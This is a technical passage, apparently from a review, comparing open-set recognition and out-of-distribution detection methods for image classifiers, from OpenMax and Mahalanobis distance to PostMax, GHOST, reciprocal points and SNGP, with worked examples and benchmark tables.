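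The formula printed in the paper does not quite match this example. It sets r_i to (α − i)/α, where α is the number of revised classes and i is the rank, so with α = 10 the top class gets a weight of only 0.9. With α = 1, the weight is 0 and nothing changes. A weight of (α + 1 − i)/α would give the top class full weight. The printed formula also uses the complement of the Weibull probability described in the text. The text's version makes more sense, because the printed one would lower the logits of the most typical images.

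Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier with about 57% accuracy. The test set had 50,000 images of known classes, 15,000 images from 360 other ImageNet classes, and 15,000 fooling images. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly (4.3% of the test set) than softmax confidence with its best threshold, and 9,847 more than the network without rejection.

Half of the images to reject were fooling images, which are particularly easy for OpenMax to reject. A fooling image has one high logit but lacks the usual pattern of logits across related classes, so its logit vector is far from the class average. An image of an unfamiliar shark species has much of the usual pattern for a known shark, and Bendale and Boult acknowledge that OpenMax will probably not reject unknown classes that are only fine-grained variants of known ones.

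They also prove that OpenMax limits open space risk, but only when distance is measured between logit vectors. In the earlier strip example, OpenMax accepts the unknown input (1, 5) because it has the same logits as the known input (1, 0).

The method did poorly in later tests on ImageNet. *GHOST* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) cites *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) as evidence that OpenMax and the extreme value machine do worse than some simple baselines. *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement* (Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues) left both methods out of its comparison as "much worse". Boult co-authored both *GHOST* and the PostMax paper, so these judgements do not come from a rival group. Rabinowitz and colleagues point out that a few extreme distances determine the Weibull fit, so a single mislabelled training image can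 distort it.

### The term that softmax cancels

Logits leave out any differences in the features that the class weights ignore. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, therefore measured distance between the features themselves. Their score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average:

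$$M(x)=-\min_k\,(z-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k)$$

Here z is the feature vector, μ_k is the average for class k, and Σ is a covariance matrix shared by all classes.

The justification comes from a connection between Gaussian distributions and softmax. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian with covariance Σ, the log density for class k is, up to a constant,

$$-\tfrac12 z^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}z+\mu_k^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}z-\tfrac12\mu_k^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k$$

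The second and third terms have the form of a logit, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax, but it is needed to detect when z is far from every class. Suppose two classes have averages at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), with a variance of 1 in each direction. Softmax gives the same class probabilities at (2, 0) and (2, 6), while the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearer average rises from 0 to 36.

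Gaussian features with a shared covariance lead to a softmax classifier, but a network trained with softmax need not have Gaussian features. Lee and colleagues say only that the features "might" follow such a distribution.

In a network trained on CIFAR-10, softmax confidence distinguished CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.899, compared with 0.939 for the Mahalanobis distance. Altering each image slightly in the direction that improves its score, and combining scores from several layers, raised the Mahalanobis AUROC to 0.991.

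Yet the same kind of distance reached only 0.597 in Dietterich and Guyer's CIFAR-10 test, where the unknowns were held-out classes. The two experiments used different networks and different versions of the method, but the choice of unknowns probably explains much of the gap.

### One large difference or many small ones

Suppose an encoder outputs 512 features that, within a known class, vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance of a known image from its class average is then a sum of 512 squared deviations. It averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32.

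A raccoon might match the dogs in every feature except one, where it is four standard deviations away. That adds 16 to its average squared distance, which is half a standard deviation of that distance, so the AUROC is about 0.64. That feature alone would give an AUROC of 0.998, but the training data do not show which one it is.

Images from a different dataset might instead differ by half a standard deviation in every feature, because the camera, resolution and backgrounds have all changed. Together, these small differences add 128 to the average squared distance, which gives an AUROC of about 0.99. This is a simple model of what Li and colleagues call irrelevant features. The distance gives every rescaled direction equal weight, so it detects changes spread over many features more easily than changes confined to a few.

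The choice of layer matters for a similar reason. Lee and colleagues found that earlier layers often detected other datasets better than the last features did. Early layers respond mostly to edges, colours and textures, which tend to differ between datasets. These would differ much less in a photo of a raccoon taken in the same garden as the training dogs, so there is less reason to expect early layers to help detect it.

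How they combined the layers was also a problem, because they chose each layer's weight using 1,000 known images and 1,000 images from the same dataset they would treat as unknown. Replacing those unknown images with adversarial examples, which need no access to the unknown dataset, made little difference for most pairs of datasets. But for one network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on house numbers, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.844, which was still above the 0.795 of softmax confidence. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) relays the objection that this kind of tuning biases a detector towards the unknowns used for tuning.

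*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) reports that Mahalanobis distance often fails when unknown images resemble known ones in meaning. The fix, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to the average of one more Gaussian, fitted to all the training images together. If a feature varies the same way within each class as across the whole training set, its contributions to the two distances cancel.

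In the example with 512 features, subtraction could remove most of the noise that hides the raccoon. But if the raccoon's one unusual feature does not help separate the known classes, subtraction removes that feature too. The relative distance therefore relies more on the features that the classifier already uses. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) improved both the plain and the relative distance on similar unknowns by adjusting the covariance, which suggests that a shared covariance matrix is part of the problem.

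### Short vectors look typical

The Mahalanobis distance also works very well on some ImageNet networks and badly on others that are just as accurate. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, traced much of this variation to the lengths of the feature vectors. If the features were Gaussian with about a thousand dimensions, their lengths would be nearly the same for every image in a class. In the networks where the distance failed, the lengths varied far more than that, both within classes and between them.

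Suppose a class average has length 10 and the features of the class's images vary around it with a variance of 1 in each of 1,000 directions. A typical known image then has a squared distance of about 1,000 from the average. If we halve all its features, the squared distance falls to about 275, with 250 from the deviations and 25 from the shortened average. The shortened vector is now much closer to the class average than those of typical known images. An unknown image with a short feature vector can therefore pass the distance test even if the vector points in an unusual direction.

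The maximum logit tends to reject short feature vectors, while the Mahalanobis distance tends to accept them. This may help explain why the distance did badly in Dietterich and Guyer's tests, where unknown images had fewer active features. Müller and Hein found the same weakness with plain black or single-colour images, which produce weak activations. For the three networks they highlight, the distance failed on between 5 and 14 of 17 sets of such artificial images.

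Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its length before computing the averages and the covariance, which eliminated all of those failures. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, it also lowered the share of unknown images accepted from 42.5% to 34.9% across 44 ImageNet networks and five datasets of unknown images, compared with 49.0% for the maximum logit. Normalisation helped on all but three of the 44 networks, and two of those three had no problem with feature length to begin with.

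The results for one network, a vision transformer called SwinV2-B, show how much depends on the unknowns. The "hard" classes are the ImageNet classes chosen for their closeness to the known ones, and NINCO is a collection checked to exclude objects from the known classes. The figures are percentages of unknown images accepted, so lower is better:

| Unknown images | Maximum logit | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
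|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, hard | 52.6 | 82.3 | 81.4 | 62.0 |
| NINCO | 38.6 | 57.2 | 58.2 | 31.3 |
| Textures | 47.7 | 35.4 | 41.5 | 28.7 |
| General photographs | 24.6 | 18.5 | 23.2 | 9.7 |
| iNaturalist species | 13.0 | 6.8 | 3.5 | 1.6 |

The plain Mahalanobis distance beat the maximum logit on textures, general photographs and iNaturalist, but did far worse on the hard classes and on NINCO. With normalisation, the distance beat the maximum logit on NINCO. Normalisation also closed about two thirds of the gap on the hard classes, but the maximum logit still did better there. The network and layer were the same throughout, so they cannot explain why the ranking changes.

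This encoder had been pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which includes the hard classes, so they were not entirely new to it. But normalisation also helped without this pretraining. In the version of SwinV2-B that was not pretrained on ImageNet-21k, Mahalanobis++ accepted 40.1% of unknown images on average, compared with 47.9% for the plain distance and 60.5% for the maximum logit.

*MahaVar* extends the normalised distance by using the distances to all the class averages. A known image tends to be much closer to one average than to any other. Squared distances of 1, 9 and 9 show this pattern, while 5, 6 and 7 would suggest an unknown that is not especially close to any class.

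### Nearest neighbours without a Gaussian

The nearest-neighbour score, which Sun and colleagues proposed in 2022, avoids fitting a distribution. It scales all feature vectors to length 1 and measures the distance from a new image to its k-th closest training image. If k is 5, the score is the distance to the fifth closest, so one stray training image near the new image cannot make it look familiar. For vectors of length 1, ordinary distance and angle give the same nearest neighbours.

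A nearest-neighbour score should suit classes whose images form several groups better than a Mahalanobis score, which measures distance from the class average. If photographs of dogs from the front and from the side lie in separate clusters, their average may fall in the empty space between them. The Mahalanobis score would then rate a point in that empty space as more typical of dogs than a point in either cluster, while the nearest-neighbour score would do the opposite.

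In practice, this flexibility does not make up for ignoring the covariance. Across the 44 ImageNet networks, the nearest-neighbour score accepted 48.9% of unknown images, about the same as the maximum logit and many more than Mahalanobis++. In the table, it also did well on textures and badly on the hard classes, as the plain Mahalanobis distance did. On CIFAR-100, Müller and Hein found smaller differences, with averages of 50.9% for nearest neighbours, 52.5% for the plain distance and 44.1% for Mahalanobis++.

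These normalised scores do not fit well with the theory of open space risk. Multiplying a feature vector by 10 leaves its direction unchanged, so a normalised score is the same for both vectors. The region it accepts is therefore a set of cones that extend outwards without limit. Bendale and Boult warned that distance measured by angle alone does not give the bound they wanted. Yet discarding the bound improved detection in most of these networks, because errors close to the known data matter more in these tests than errors infinitely far away.

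### Modelling the pixels instead

A deep generative density model seems to avoid the problem of learned features because it models the images themselves. It learns how likely each combination of pixel values is, without class labels. If it learned the distribution of the training photographs, one could reject any image with a low likelihood.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) found that models trained on CIFAR-10 assigned a higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. A system that rejects low-likelihood images would therefore accept the house numbers more readily than the known classes.

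This happens partly because the density can be high in places where data almost never fall. Suppose the training data follow a Gaussian distribution with 1,000 independent dimensions, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Apart from a constant, the log density at x is −‖x‖²/2. Typical training points have a squared length of about 1,000, so their log density is about −500. Points from an unknown class with the same mean but half the standard deviation have a squared length of about 250, so their log density is about −125. Nearly every unknown point therefore has a higher density than nearly every known point, even though the model matches the training distribution exactly. Nalisnick and colleagues pointed out that images of house numbers have a similar average to CIFAR-10 images but less variation.

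The Mahalanobis distance made short feature vectors look typical for the same mathematical reason, since it is a Gaussian log density up to constants. One possible correction is to reject images with unusually high density as well as those with unusually low density. That would catch the unknown class with half the spread, but it would miss any unknown class whose densities match those of the training images.

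A second cause is that smooth images are easy to predict. The likelihood of an image combines the probabilities of all its pixel values, and a pixel on a plain wall is nearly determined by its neighbours. Smooth images can therefore get high likelihoods whatever they show. A common correction compares the image's likelihood with its likelihood under a second model, which captures general image statistics. Like the relative Mahalanobis distance, this comparison cancels the part of the score that both models share.

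Neither correction makes the model give more weight to the features that define a class. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. If a raccoon's tail fills 5% of the image, it directly affects about 150 of them, and the garden, lighting and fur affect the rest. A model of raw pixels retains the information about the tail, but the rest of the image can outweigh it.

Whether an input has low density depends on the features used to describe it. If x is uniform between 0 and 1, the values 0.1 and 0.9 have equal densities. Describing the same inputs by y = x² makes the density 5 at the first and about 0.56 at the second, so the first looks nine times as typical even though the inputs and their probabilities have not changed. Pixels are also just one choice of features, so density measured on them is not inherently more correct than density measured on others.

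### PostMax, GHOST and longer vectors for unknowns

The most recent methods return to learned features and combine distance or feature magnitude with the logits. Cruz and colleagues began by observing that unknown images had longer feature vectors than known ones in several networks trained on ImageNet-1k, which contradicts the earlier results on CIFAR-10.

For one class in a large vision transformer, known images had an average feature magnitude of 3.48. Unknown images that the network assigned to the same class came from five collections, whose averages ranged from 5.26 to 5.92. The comparison covers only these mislabelled unknowns, with just 20 images per collection, though Cruz and colleagues report the same tendency across networks. The unknown images activated features that were weak in the known class. Some of these features may describe the 999 other known classes, so the result does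 not show that the network detects novelty itself.

PostMax divides the largest logit by the feature magnitude:

$$\frac{v_k}{\lVert z\rVert}=\lVert w_k\rVert\cos\theta_k+\frac{b_k}{\lVert z\rVert}$$

A long vector therefore no longer gets a high score from its length alone. Suppose a known image has length 3.5 and a normalised logit of 2.6, and an unknown image has length 5.4 and a normalised logit of 1.8. These values are close to the averages in the example from Cruz and colleagues. The original logits are 9.1 and 9.7, so the unknown image scores higher on maximum logit, while the known image scores higher on PostMax.

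PostMax then fits a generalised Pareto distribution, another model from extreme value theory, to the normalised logits of correctly classified training images. It uses this distribution to convert each score into a cumulative probability. The conversion never reverses the order of two scores, so any gain in AUROC must come from dividing by the magnitude rather than from the fit.

Dividing the logits by the length of the feature vector is less useful if unknown images have shorter vectors. In the earlier example, the dog had features (2, 2, 2) and a logit of 12, and the raccoon had features (2, 0.5, 0) and a logit of 5. The dog's logit was 2.4 times the raccoon's. After division, the scores are about 3.5 and 2.4, and the ratio falls to 1.4. Whether PostMax helps therefore depends on the network.

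GHOST allows for deviations in either direction. Rabinowitz and colleagues compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every feature for every class, and divide the largest logit by the total deviation from the predicted class:

$$\gamma=\frac{v_k}{\sum_d |z_d-\mu_{k,d}|/\sigma_{k,d}}$$

Suppose the three dog features each have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. An ordinary dog with features (2.5, 1.5, 2) has a logit of 12 and a total deviation of 2, so its GHOST score is 12/2 = 6. An unknown object with features (6, 0, 0) also has a logit of 12, so a maximum-logit test would accept it. But its total deviation is 16, so its GHOST score is only 12/16 = 0.75.

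Rabinowitz and colleagues describe the method as consistent with the formal theory of open set recognition, but this holds only if the threshold is high enough. Far from the class average, the logit and the total deviation can both grow in proportion to distance, so their ratio may not fall to zero. In the example, the score approaches 1 as the first feature grows without limit. A threshold above 1 would reject such inputs, but a lower one would accept an unbounded region.

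The Gaussian assumption is also only approximate. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested 1.28 million feature distributions in one of their two main networks and rejected normality for 2.79% of them, which they regard as the rate expected by chance. But their test included a correction that should make even one false rejection unlikely, so about 36,000 of the distributions are probably not Gaussian. The rejection rate was higher, at 8.27%, for DenseNet-121, an older network on which GHOST performed poorly.

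The PostMax and GHOST papers both report results for ConvNeXtV2-H, a large convolutional network trained only on ImageNet-1k. The figures are AUROCs:

| Unknown images | Softmax confidence | Maximum logit | PostMax | GHOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, easy | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| NINCO | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| OpenImage-O (general photographs) | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet, hard | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

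The PostMax figure for the hard classes comes from a test with different images of the known classes, so the gap between PostMax and GHOST there is only approximate. Both methods improved on the two simple scores in every row. Against photographs of places, however, softmax confidence was slightly better than GHOST on this network, at 0.832 to 0.827.

Softmax confidence beats the maximum logit throughout the table, whereas Dietterich and Guyer found the opposite. Longer vectors for unknown images would explain the difference, because they raise the largest logit. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026) separates scores that use magnitude, including the maximum logit, PostMax and GHOST, from scores that do not, including softmax confidence and OpenMax when it measures distance by angle. However, softmax confidence does depend partly on magnitude,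 since doubling logits of 4, 1 and 0 raises it from 0.94 to 0.997.

*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) combines the two kinds of evidence by multiplying a similarity to the predicted class by a normalised logit. It reports higher open-set classification rates than PostMax achieves.

Unknown classes that resemble known ones remain difficult for all these methods. When GHOST accepted 95% of known images on ConvNeXtV2-H, it also accepted 65% of images from these hard classes, compared with 76% for softmax confidence.

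A better ranking does not guarantee better decisions either, because someone has to choose the threshold before the unknown classes appear. Cruz and colleagues tested this by choosing thresholds with the easy unknown classes and applying them to the hard ones. They counted a decision as correct if the system named a known image correctly or rejected an unknown one. On a vision transformer called Hiera-H, PostMax had a higher AUROC than softmax confidence on the hard classes (0.77 against 0.73) but made the correct decision for fewer images (63.4% against 67.3%).

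## Can a different training objective keep the information that unknowns need?

A score computed after training cannot use a difference that the encoder has discarded. Several groups have therefore changed the training, still using only images of known classes. Some add a second task, such as reconstructing the image. Others constrain where the known classes lie in feature space, or how far apart the features of two different inputs must stay.

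Many of these methods are tested on the same benchmark, which randomly splits the classes of one dataset into known and unknown and averages the AUROC over five splits. The split is six known and four unknown classes for CIFAR-10, and 20 known and 180 unknown for TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. In most published tables, softmax confidence has an AUROC of 0.677 on CIFAR-10 and 0.577 on TinyImageNet.

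### Reconstructing the image

A network that has to redraw an image needs details that a classifier can ignore. Yoshihashi, Shao and colleagues (2018), in *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition*, trained a network to do both. Their method, CROSR, minimises

$$L=-\log p_y+\lVert x-\tilde x\rVert$$

where p_y is the softmax probability of the correct class and x̃ is the network's reconstruction of the image x. At several depths, a side branch compresses the features to 32 numbers, and a decoder uses these compressed vectors to rebuild the image. The main path keeps its full width, so accuracy on CIFAR-10 barely drops, from 93.4% to 93.0%.

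To reject unknowns, CROSR joins an image's logits and compressed vectors into one vector and applies the OpenMax procedure to that vector's distance from each class average. Two images with identical logits can then get different scores if their compressed vectors differ.

But the network learns to reconstruct only known images. In the earlier strip example, every known input has x₂ = 0, so the decoder can output 0 for x₂ without any information from the encoder. Training still doesn't push the encoder to keep x₂, and the unknown input (1, 5) still gets the same features as the known input (1, 0). Photographs are a less extreme case because their backgrounds and textures vary a lot. For example, a feature learned to reconstruct a striped fence may also respond to a raccoon's tail.

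The reconstruction error would reveal the unknown input in the strip, since the decoder returns (1, 0), which is 5 units from (1, 5). CROSR doesn't use this error as its score, but C2AE, another autoencoder method, does. However, several researchers have found that reconstruction error alone is a poor measure of whether a class is new.

Yoshihashi and colleagues tested CROSR with all ten CIFAR-10 classes as known and images from other datasets as unknown. They report the F1-score, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the ten classes and "unknown". With cropped ImageNet photographs as the unknowns, the results for two networks were:

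| Training | Rejection based on | Plain network | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Logits | 0.660 | 0.696 |
| Labels and reconstruction | Logits | 0.655 | 0.729 |
| Labels and reconstruction | Logits and compressed vectors | 0.721 | 0.733 |

They conclude that adding the reconstruction error to the loss doesn't help on natural images unless the rejection rule also uses the compressed vectors. This is true of the plain network, but in DenseNet nearly all of the improvement came from the change in training, and the compressed vectors added only 0.004.

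The gain was also tiny when the unknown classes came from the same dataset as the known ones. On TinyImageNet, CROSR had an AUROC of 0.670, compared with 0.666 for OpenMax when Yoshihashi and colleagues reran it.

### A density model that shares the classifier's features

Density models on raw pixels tend to fail because most of an image has little to do with its class. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Hybrid Models for Open Set Recognition*, fitted the density to learned features instead, and trained the features for both purposes at once. Their system, OpenHybrid, has an encoder F, a classifier, and a flow, which is an invertible network that computes an exact density for its input. The loss is

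$$L=-\log p(y\mid x)-\lambda\log p_{\text{flow}}\big(F(x)\big)$$

with λ set to 1. The system rejects an image if the log density of its features falls below a threshold, which is the lowest value in the training set plus an adjustable margin.

Zhang and colleagues argue that features learned only for classification may not be the ones that reveal an unknown class. The second term in their loss does not obviously fix this. It measures the density of the features rather than of the image, so the encoder can raise it by squeezing the features together. Halving every feature adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the log density per feature, and the classifier can compensate by doubling its weights. The flow can undo a uniform shrinkage, so an unknown input would still stand out. But the loss falls further if the encoder removes all variation along some direction, and the flow cannot restore that variation.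 Van Amersfoort and colleagues proved that encoders trained with a Gaussian process have a similar tendency.

The reported results are nevertheless very good. OpenHybrid's AUROC was 0.950 on CIFAR-10 and 0.793 on TinyImageNet, compared with 0.583 and 0.520 for an earlier hybrid that applies the flow directly to the pixels. OpenHybrid also separated CIFAR-10 from photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.998, so it avoided the failure in which a density model assigns higher likelihood to the house numbers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the encoder turns a distribution with many peaks into one that suits the flow, but say they cannot prove it.

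They also compared joint training with training the encoder and classifier first, freezing them, and then fitting the flow. Joint training raised the F-score from 0.791 to 0.865 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.842 to 0.912 on house numbers. If the comparison is fair, it counts against the idea that learning everything together is always the problem. But an F-score depends on the threshold, and they used the same margin of 80 for both versions even though the two flows may produce log densities on different scales. A badly placed threshold could therefore explain some of the gap.

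### Fixed places for the known classes

OpenMax measures distance from a class average. But cross-entropy depends only on differences between logits, so it doesn't require the images of a class to lie near their average.

Hassen (2018), in *Learning a Neural-network-based Representation for Open Set Recognition*, replaced cross-entropy with a loss that uses distance directly:

$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\lVert z_i-\mu_{y_i}\rVert^2-\min_{m\neq n}\lVert\mu_m-\mu_n\rVert^2$$

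The first term is the average squared distance between an example's vector z and its class average μ, and the second is the squared distance between the two closest class averages. Minimising the loss makes the classes compact and pushes the closest pair apart, which leaves more room between them for unknowns. Over 30 runs, training with this loss raised the average AUROC from 0.928 to 0.959 on handwritten digits, and from 0.776 to 0.856 on Android malware, where new families appear regularly.

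Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, in *Class Anchor Clustering*, fix the class centres before training starts. With dogs, frogs and birds as the known classes, the logit space has three dimensions, and the centres, called anchors, sit at (10, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10). If d_k is the distance from an image's logits to anchor k, the loss is

$$L=\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{\,d_y-d_j}\Big)+0.1\,d_y$$

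The first term makes the image closer to the correct anchor than to the others, and the second pulls the image towards the correct anchor. After training, the method moves each anchor to the average of the correctly classified training images in its class.

The rejection score for class k is d_k multiplied by one minus the softmax of the negative distances for that class. The system rejects an image if the lowest of these scores is above a threshold. For example, a dog at (9, 1, 0) is 1.4 from its anchor and more than 12 from the others, so its score is about 0.00003. A raccoon at (4, 2, 2) is 6.6 from the dog anchor and 9.2 from the other two, so its score is 0.91. A threshold of 0.1 accepts the dog and rejects the raccoon.

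Miller and colleagues describe this rule as minimising open space risk because inputs farther from the centres are more likely to be rejected. The accepted region does end, but it can be very large. An input at (100, 0, 0) is 90 units from the dog anchor, but its score is only 0.005 because it is even farther from the other anchors. With a threshold of 0.1, the system accepts points on this axis out to more than 1,100, even though the training dogs lie around 10.

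Anchors also do not restore lost information. In the strip example, the encoder can send the two known classes to their anchors using x₁ alone, and the unknown input (1, 5) then lands exactly on the second anchor. Miller and colleagues note that equally spaced anchors may limit how meaningful the features are.

### Reciprocal points

Chen, Qiao and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Open Set Network with Discriminative Reciprocal Points*, turn the usual arrangement around. Each class gets a learned point that stands for everything outside the class, and the network assigns an image to the class whose reciprocal point is *farthest* away. For an image with features z and a reciprocal point p_k, the class probabilities are

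$$p(y=k\mid x)=\frac{e^{\gamma\lVert z-p_k\rVert^2}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2}}$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability plus λ(‖z − p_y‖² − R_y)², where R_y is a learned margin. The first term pushes each known class away from its reciprocal point, and the second keeps it from going too far. The known classes should end up around the edge of the feature space, with the unknowns in the middle. The rejection score is the distance to the farthest reciprocal point, and a low score means "unknown".

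In one dimension, let dog's reciprocal point be at −1 and frog's at 1, with γ = 0.5. A typical dog at 2 has squared distances of 9 and 1 from these points, so its probability of being a dog is 0.98 and its rejection score is 9. An unknown at 0 has squared distances of 1 and 1, and its low score of 1 leads to rejection. But an unknown at 5 scores 36 and is accepted as a dog. The margin penalises a training image that lies that far out, but it doesn't limit where unknowns can lie.

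Like the Gaussian log densities behind the Mahalanobis distance, the squared distances in the classification term share a part across classes, here ‖z‖², that softmax cancels, leaving an ordinary logit for each class. With one reciprocal point per class, the method is therefore a standard softmax classifier with some ties between its weights and constants. Any benefit during training has to come from the margin term. The rejection score keeps the ‖z‖² part, so it also favours long feature vectors.

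An experiment by Chen and colleagues fits this analysis. They collected photographs of 300 types of aircraft, trained on 180 of them and treated the other 120 as unknown. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.771. Reciprocal points had an AUROC of 0.646 without the margin term and 0.831 with it.

*Adversarial Reciprocal Points Learning for Open Set Recognition* (2021) tightens the margin constraint and adds a generator that produces confusing images for training.

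### Gains over copied baselines

The published improvements from these methods look large. On TinyImageNet, class anchor clustering reports an AUROC of 0.760, compared with 0.577 for softmax confidence. But the papers mostly copy the figures for older methods from one another, and those figures disagree:

| Method | Dataset | Lowest published AUROC | Highest published AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMax | TinyImageNet | 0.576 | 0.666 |
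| CROSR | TinyImageNet | 0.589 | 0.670 |
| C2AE | TinyImageNet | 0.581 | 0.748 |
| C2AE | CIFAR-10 | 0.711 | 0.895 |

The higher OpenMax figure comes from a rerun by Yoshihashi and colleagues, who thought different starting weights might explain the difference. That rerun alone closes about half of the gap between the older OpenMax figure and the one for class anchor clustering. For CROSR, Zhang and colleagues and Miller and colleagues both list 0.589, well below the 0.670 in the original paper. The lower C2AE figures come from Miller and colleagues, and the higher ones from Zhang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues. Because the baselines vary this much, a ranking compiled from separate papers is not very reliable.

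The choice of network matters about as much as the choice of loss. With the benchmark's standard encoder, reciprocal points had an AUROC of 0.688 on TinyImageNet, 0.111 higher than softmax confidence. When Chen and colleagues switched to a Wide ResNet, a larger modern architecture, the AUROC rose another 0.121 to 0.809. They did not report results for softmax confidence with that network on this benchmark.

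Gains are smaller when methods are compared on the same network architecture. Miller and colleagues trained one architecture with several distance losses, including centre loss, an older face recognition method that combines cross-entropy with a term that pulls features towards their class centre. With fixed anchors for both, centre loss had an AUROC of 0.765 on TinyImageNet and class anchor clustering had 0.772. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 0.786 and 0.803. Fixing the anchors instead of learning them raised the AUROC of class anchor clustering on TinyImageNet from 0.764 to 0.772.

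They also measured how much the known and unknown images overlap in their distance to the nearest class centre, on a scale where 1 means identical distributions. On TinyImageNet, the overlap was 0.984 after training with cross-entropy and 0.913 after training with anchors, so the anchors help but most of the overlap remains.

Reciprocal points compare most favourably on a fixed network in the aircraft test, where they gain 0.060 over softmax confidence. Closed-set accuracy also rose, from 85.7% to 88.8%, so the loss may have helped partly by producing a better classifier. On a version of ImageNet with few images for many classes, AUROC rose from 0.533 to 0.551, which is still close to chance. A 2026 comparison found that reciprocal points add little over cross-entropy.

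### Keeping different inputs apart

None of the losses so far prevents feature collapse. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) addresses it directly with SNGP, which constrains the encoder and replaces the last layer.

The constraint relies on residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. A residual block computes h(x) = x + g(x). If g changes by at most α times the distance between two inputs, with α below 1, it can cancel only part of the difference between them:

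$$\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert\ \ge\ \lVert x-x'\rVert-\lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

By the same reasoning, the block stretches a distance by at most 1 + α. For a stack of B blocks, this gives the two-sided bi-Lipschitz bound from earlier, with explicit constants:

$$(1-\alpha)^{B}\,\lVert x-x'\rVert\ \le\ \lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert\ \le\ (1+\alpha)^{B}\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

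The left side is the one that rules out feature collapse.

In the strip example, the constraint stops a block from erasing x₂, because g would have to subtract all of x₂, which requires α = 1. With α = 0.5, one block leaves (1, 0) and (1, 5) at least 2.5 apart.

SNGP enforces the limit with spectral normalisation. After each training step, it estimates the largest factor by which a weight matrix can stretch a vector, and scales the matrix down if that factor exceeds a chosen bound c. Standard activation functions such as ReLU do not increase distances, so setting c below 1 also keeps the stretch factor of g below 1.

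The new last layer is an approximate Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training features. With a single noise-free training example, the variance at distance r is 1 − e^(−r²), which is 0 at the example and 0.998 at a distance of 2.5. In the strip, a separation of 2.5 would therefore be enough to mark (1, 5) as unfamiliar.

Liu and colleagues tested the two parts separately on a Wide ResNet, averaging over ten training runs. They report the area under the precision-recall curve, where higher is better. Unlike AUROC, its chance level depends on the share of unknown images:

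| Training | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 against house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.835 | 0.745 | 0.781 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.859 | 0.745 | 0.974 |
| Gaussian process only | 0.887 | 0.746 | 0.976 |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.905 | 0.801 | 0.990 |
| Ensemble of ten ordinary networks | 0.888 | 0.780 | 0.964 |

This is better evidence than most of the benchmark results above, because the architecture stays the same and closed-set accuracy hardly changes (95.9% for SNGP and 96.0% for the ordinary network on CIFAR-10). With CIFAR-100 as the known classes and CIFAR-10 as the unknown, neither part helped by itself, but together they raised the result by 0.056. This fits the theory, because a distance-aware layer needs features that preserve distance and vice versa. However, Liu and colleagues chose an uncertainty score that they had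 found to work better for distance-aware models.

SNGP also did well on a text task that resembles open set recognition more closely, in which a chatbot had to recognise requests for 150 services and reject requests outside its scope. SNGP raised the AUROC from 0.897 to 0.969. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, ranks SNGP among the strongest methods that use a single network.

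Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), by Mukhoti and colleagues, keeps the residual connections and spectral normalisation but drops the Gaussian process. It trains an ordinary softmax classifier, then fits one Gaussian per class to the features and treats low density as a sign of an unknown. It therefore works only if the constraint preserves the relevant differences and the Gaussians fit the features well.

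### Is pixel distance worth preserving?

The guarantee is weaker in real networks than in the strip. With α = 0.5 and 12 blocks, the lower factor is about 0.0002 and the upper factor about 130. Two inputs 5 units apart could end up 0.001 or 650 units apart without violating the bound. Image classifiers also reduce resolution across their layers, and a network that does this cannot satisfy the lower bound for all inputs, as an earlier result showed.

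People often set the bound too loosely for the proof to apply. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty methods, runs SNGP with a bound of 6 on each weight matrix, but the proof requires a bound below 1. Liu and colleagues leave the bound adjustable because other parts of the network, such as dropout and batch normalisation, also rescale the blocks. At such settings, spectral normalisation may still make collapse less likely, but it no longer rules it out.

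Which distance the encoder preserves also matters. Liu and colleagues want it to preserve a meaningful distance between images, and argue that the two-sided bound encourages this. The upper bound makes the features less sensitive to meaningless changes in the pixels, and the lower bound keeps them sensitive to meaningful ones.

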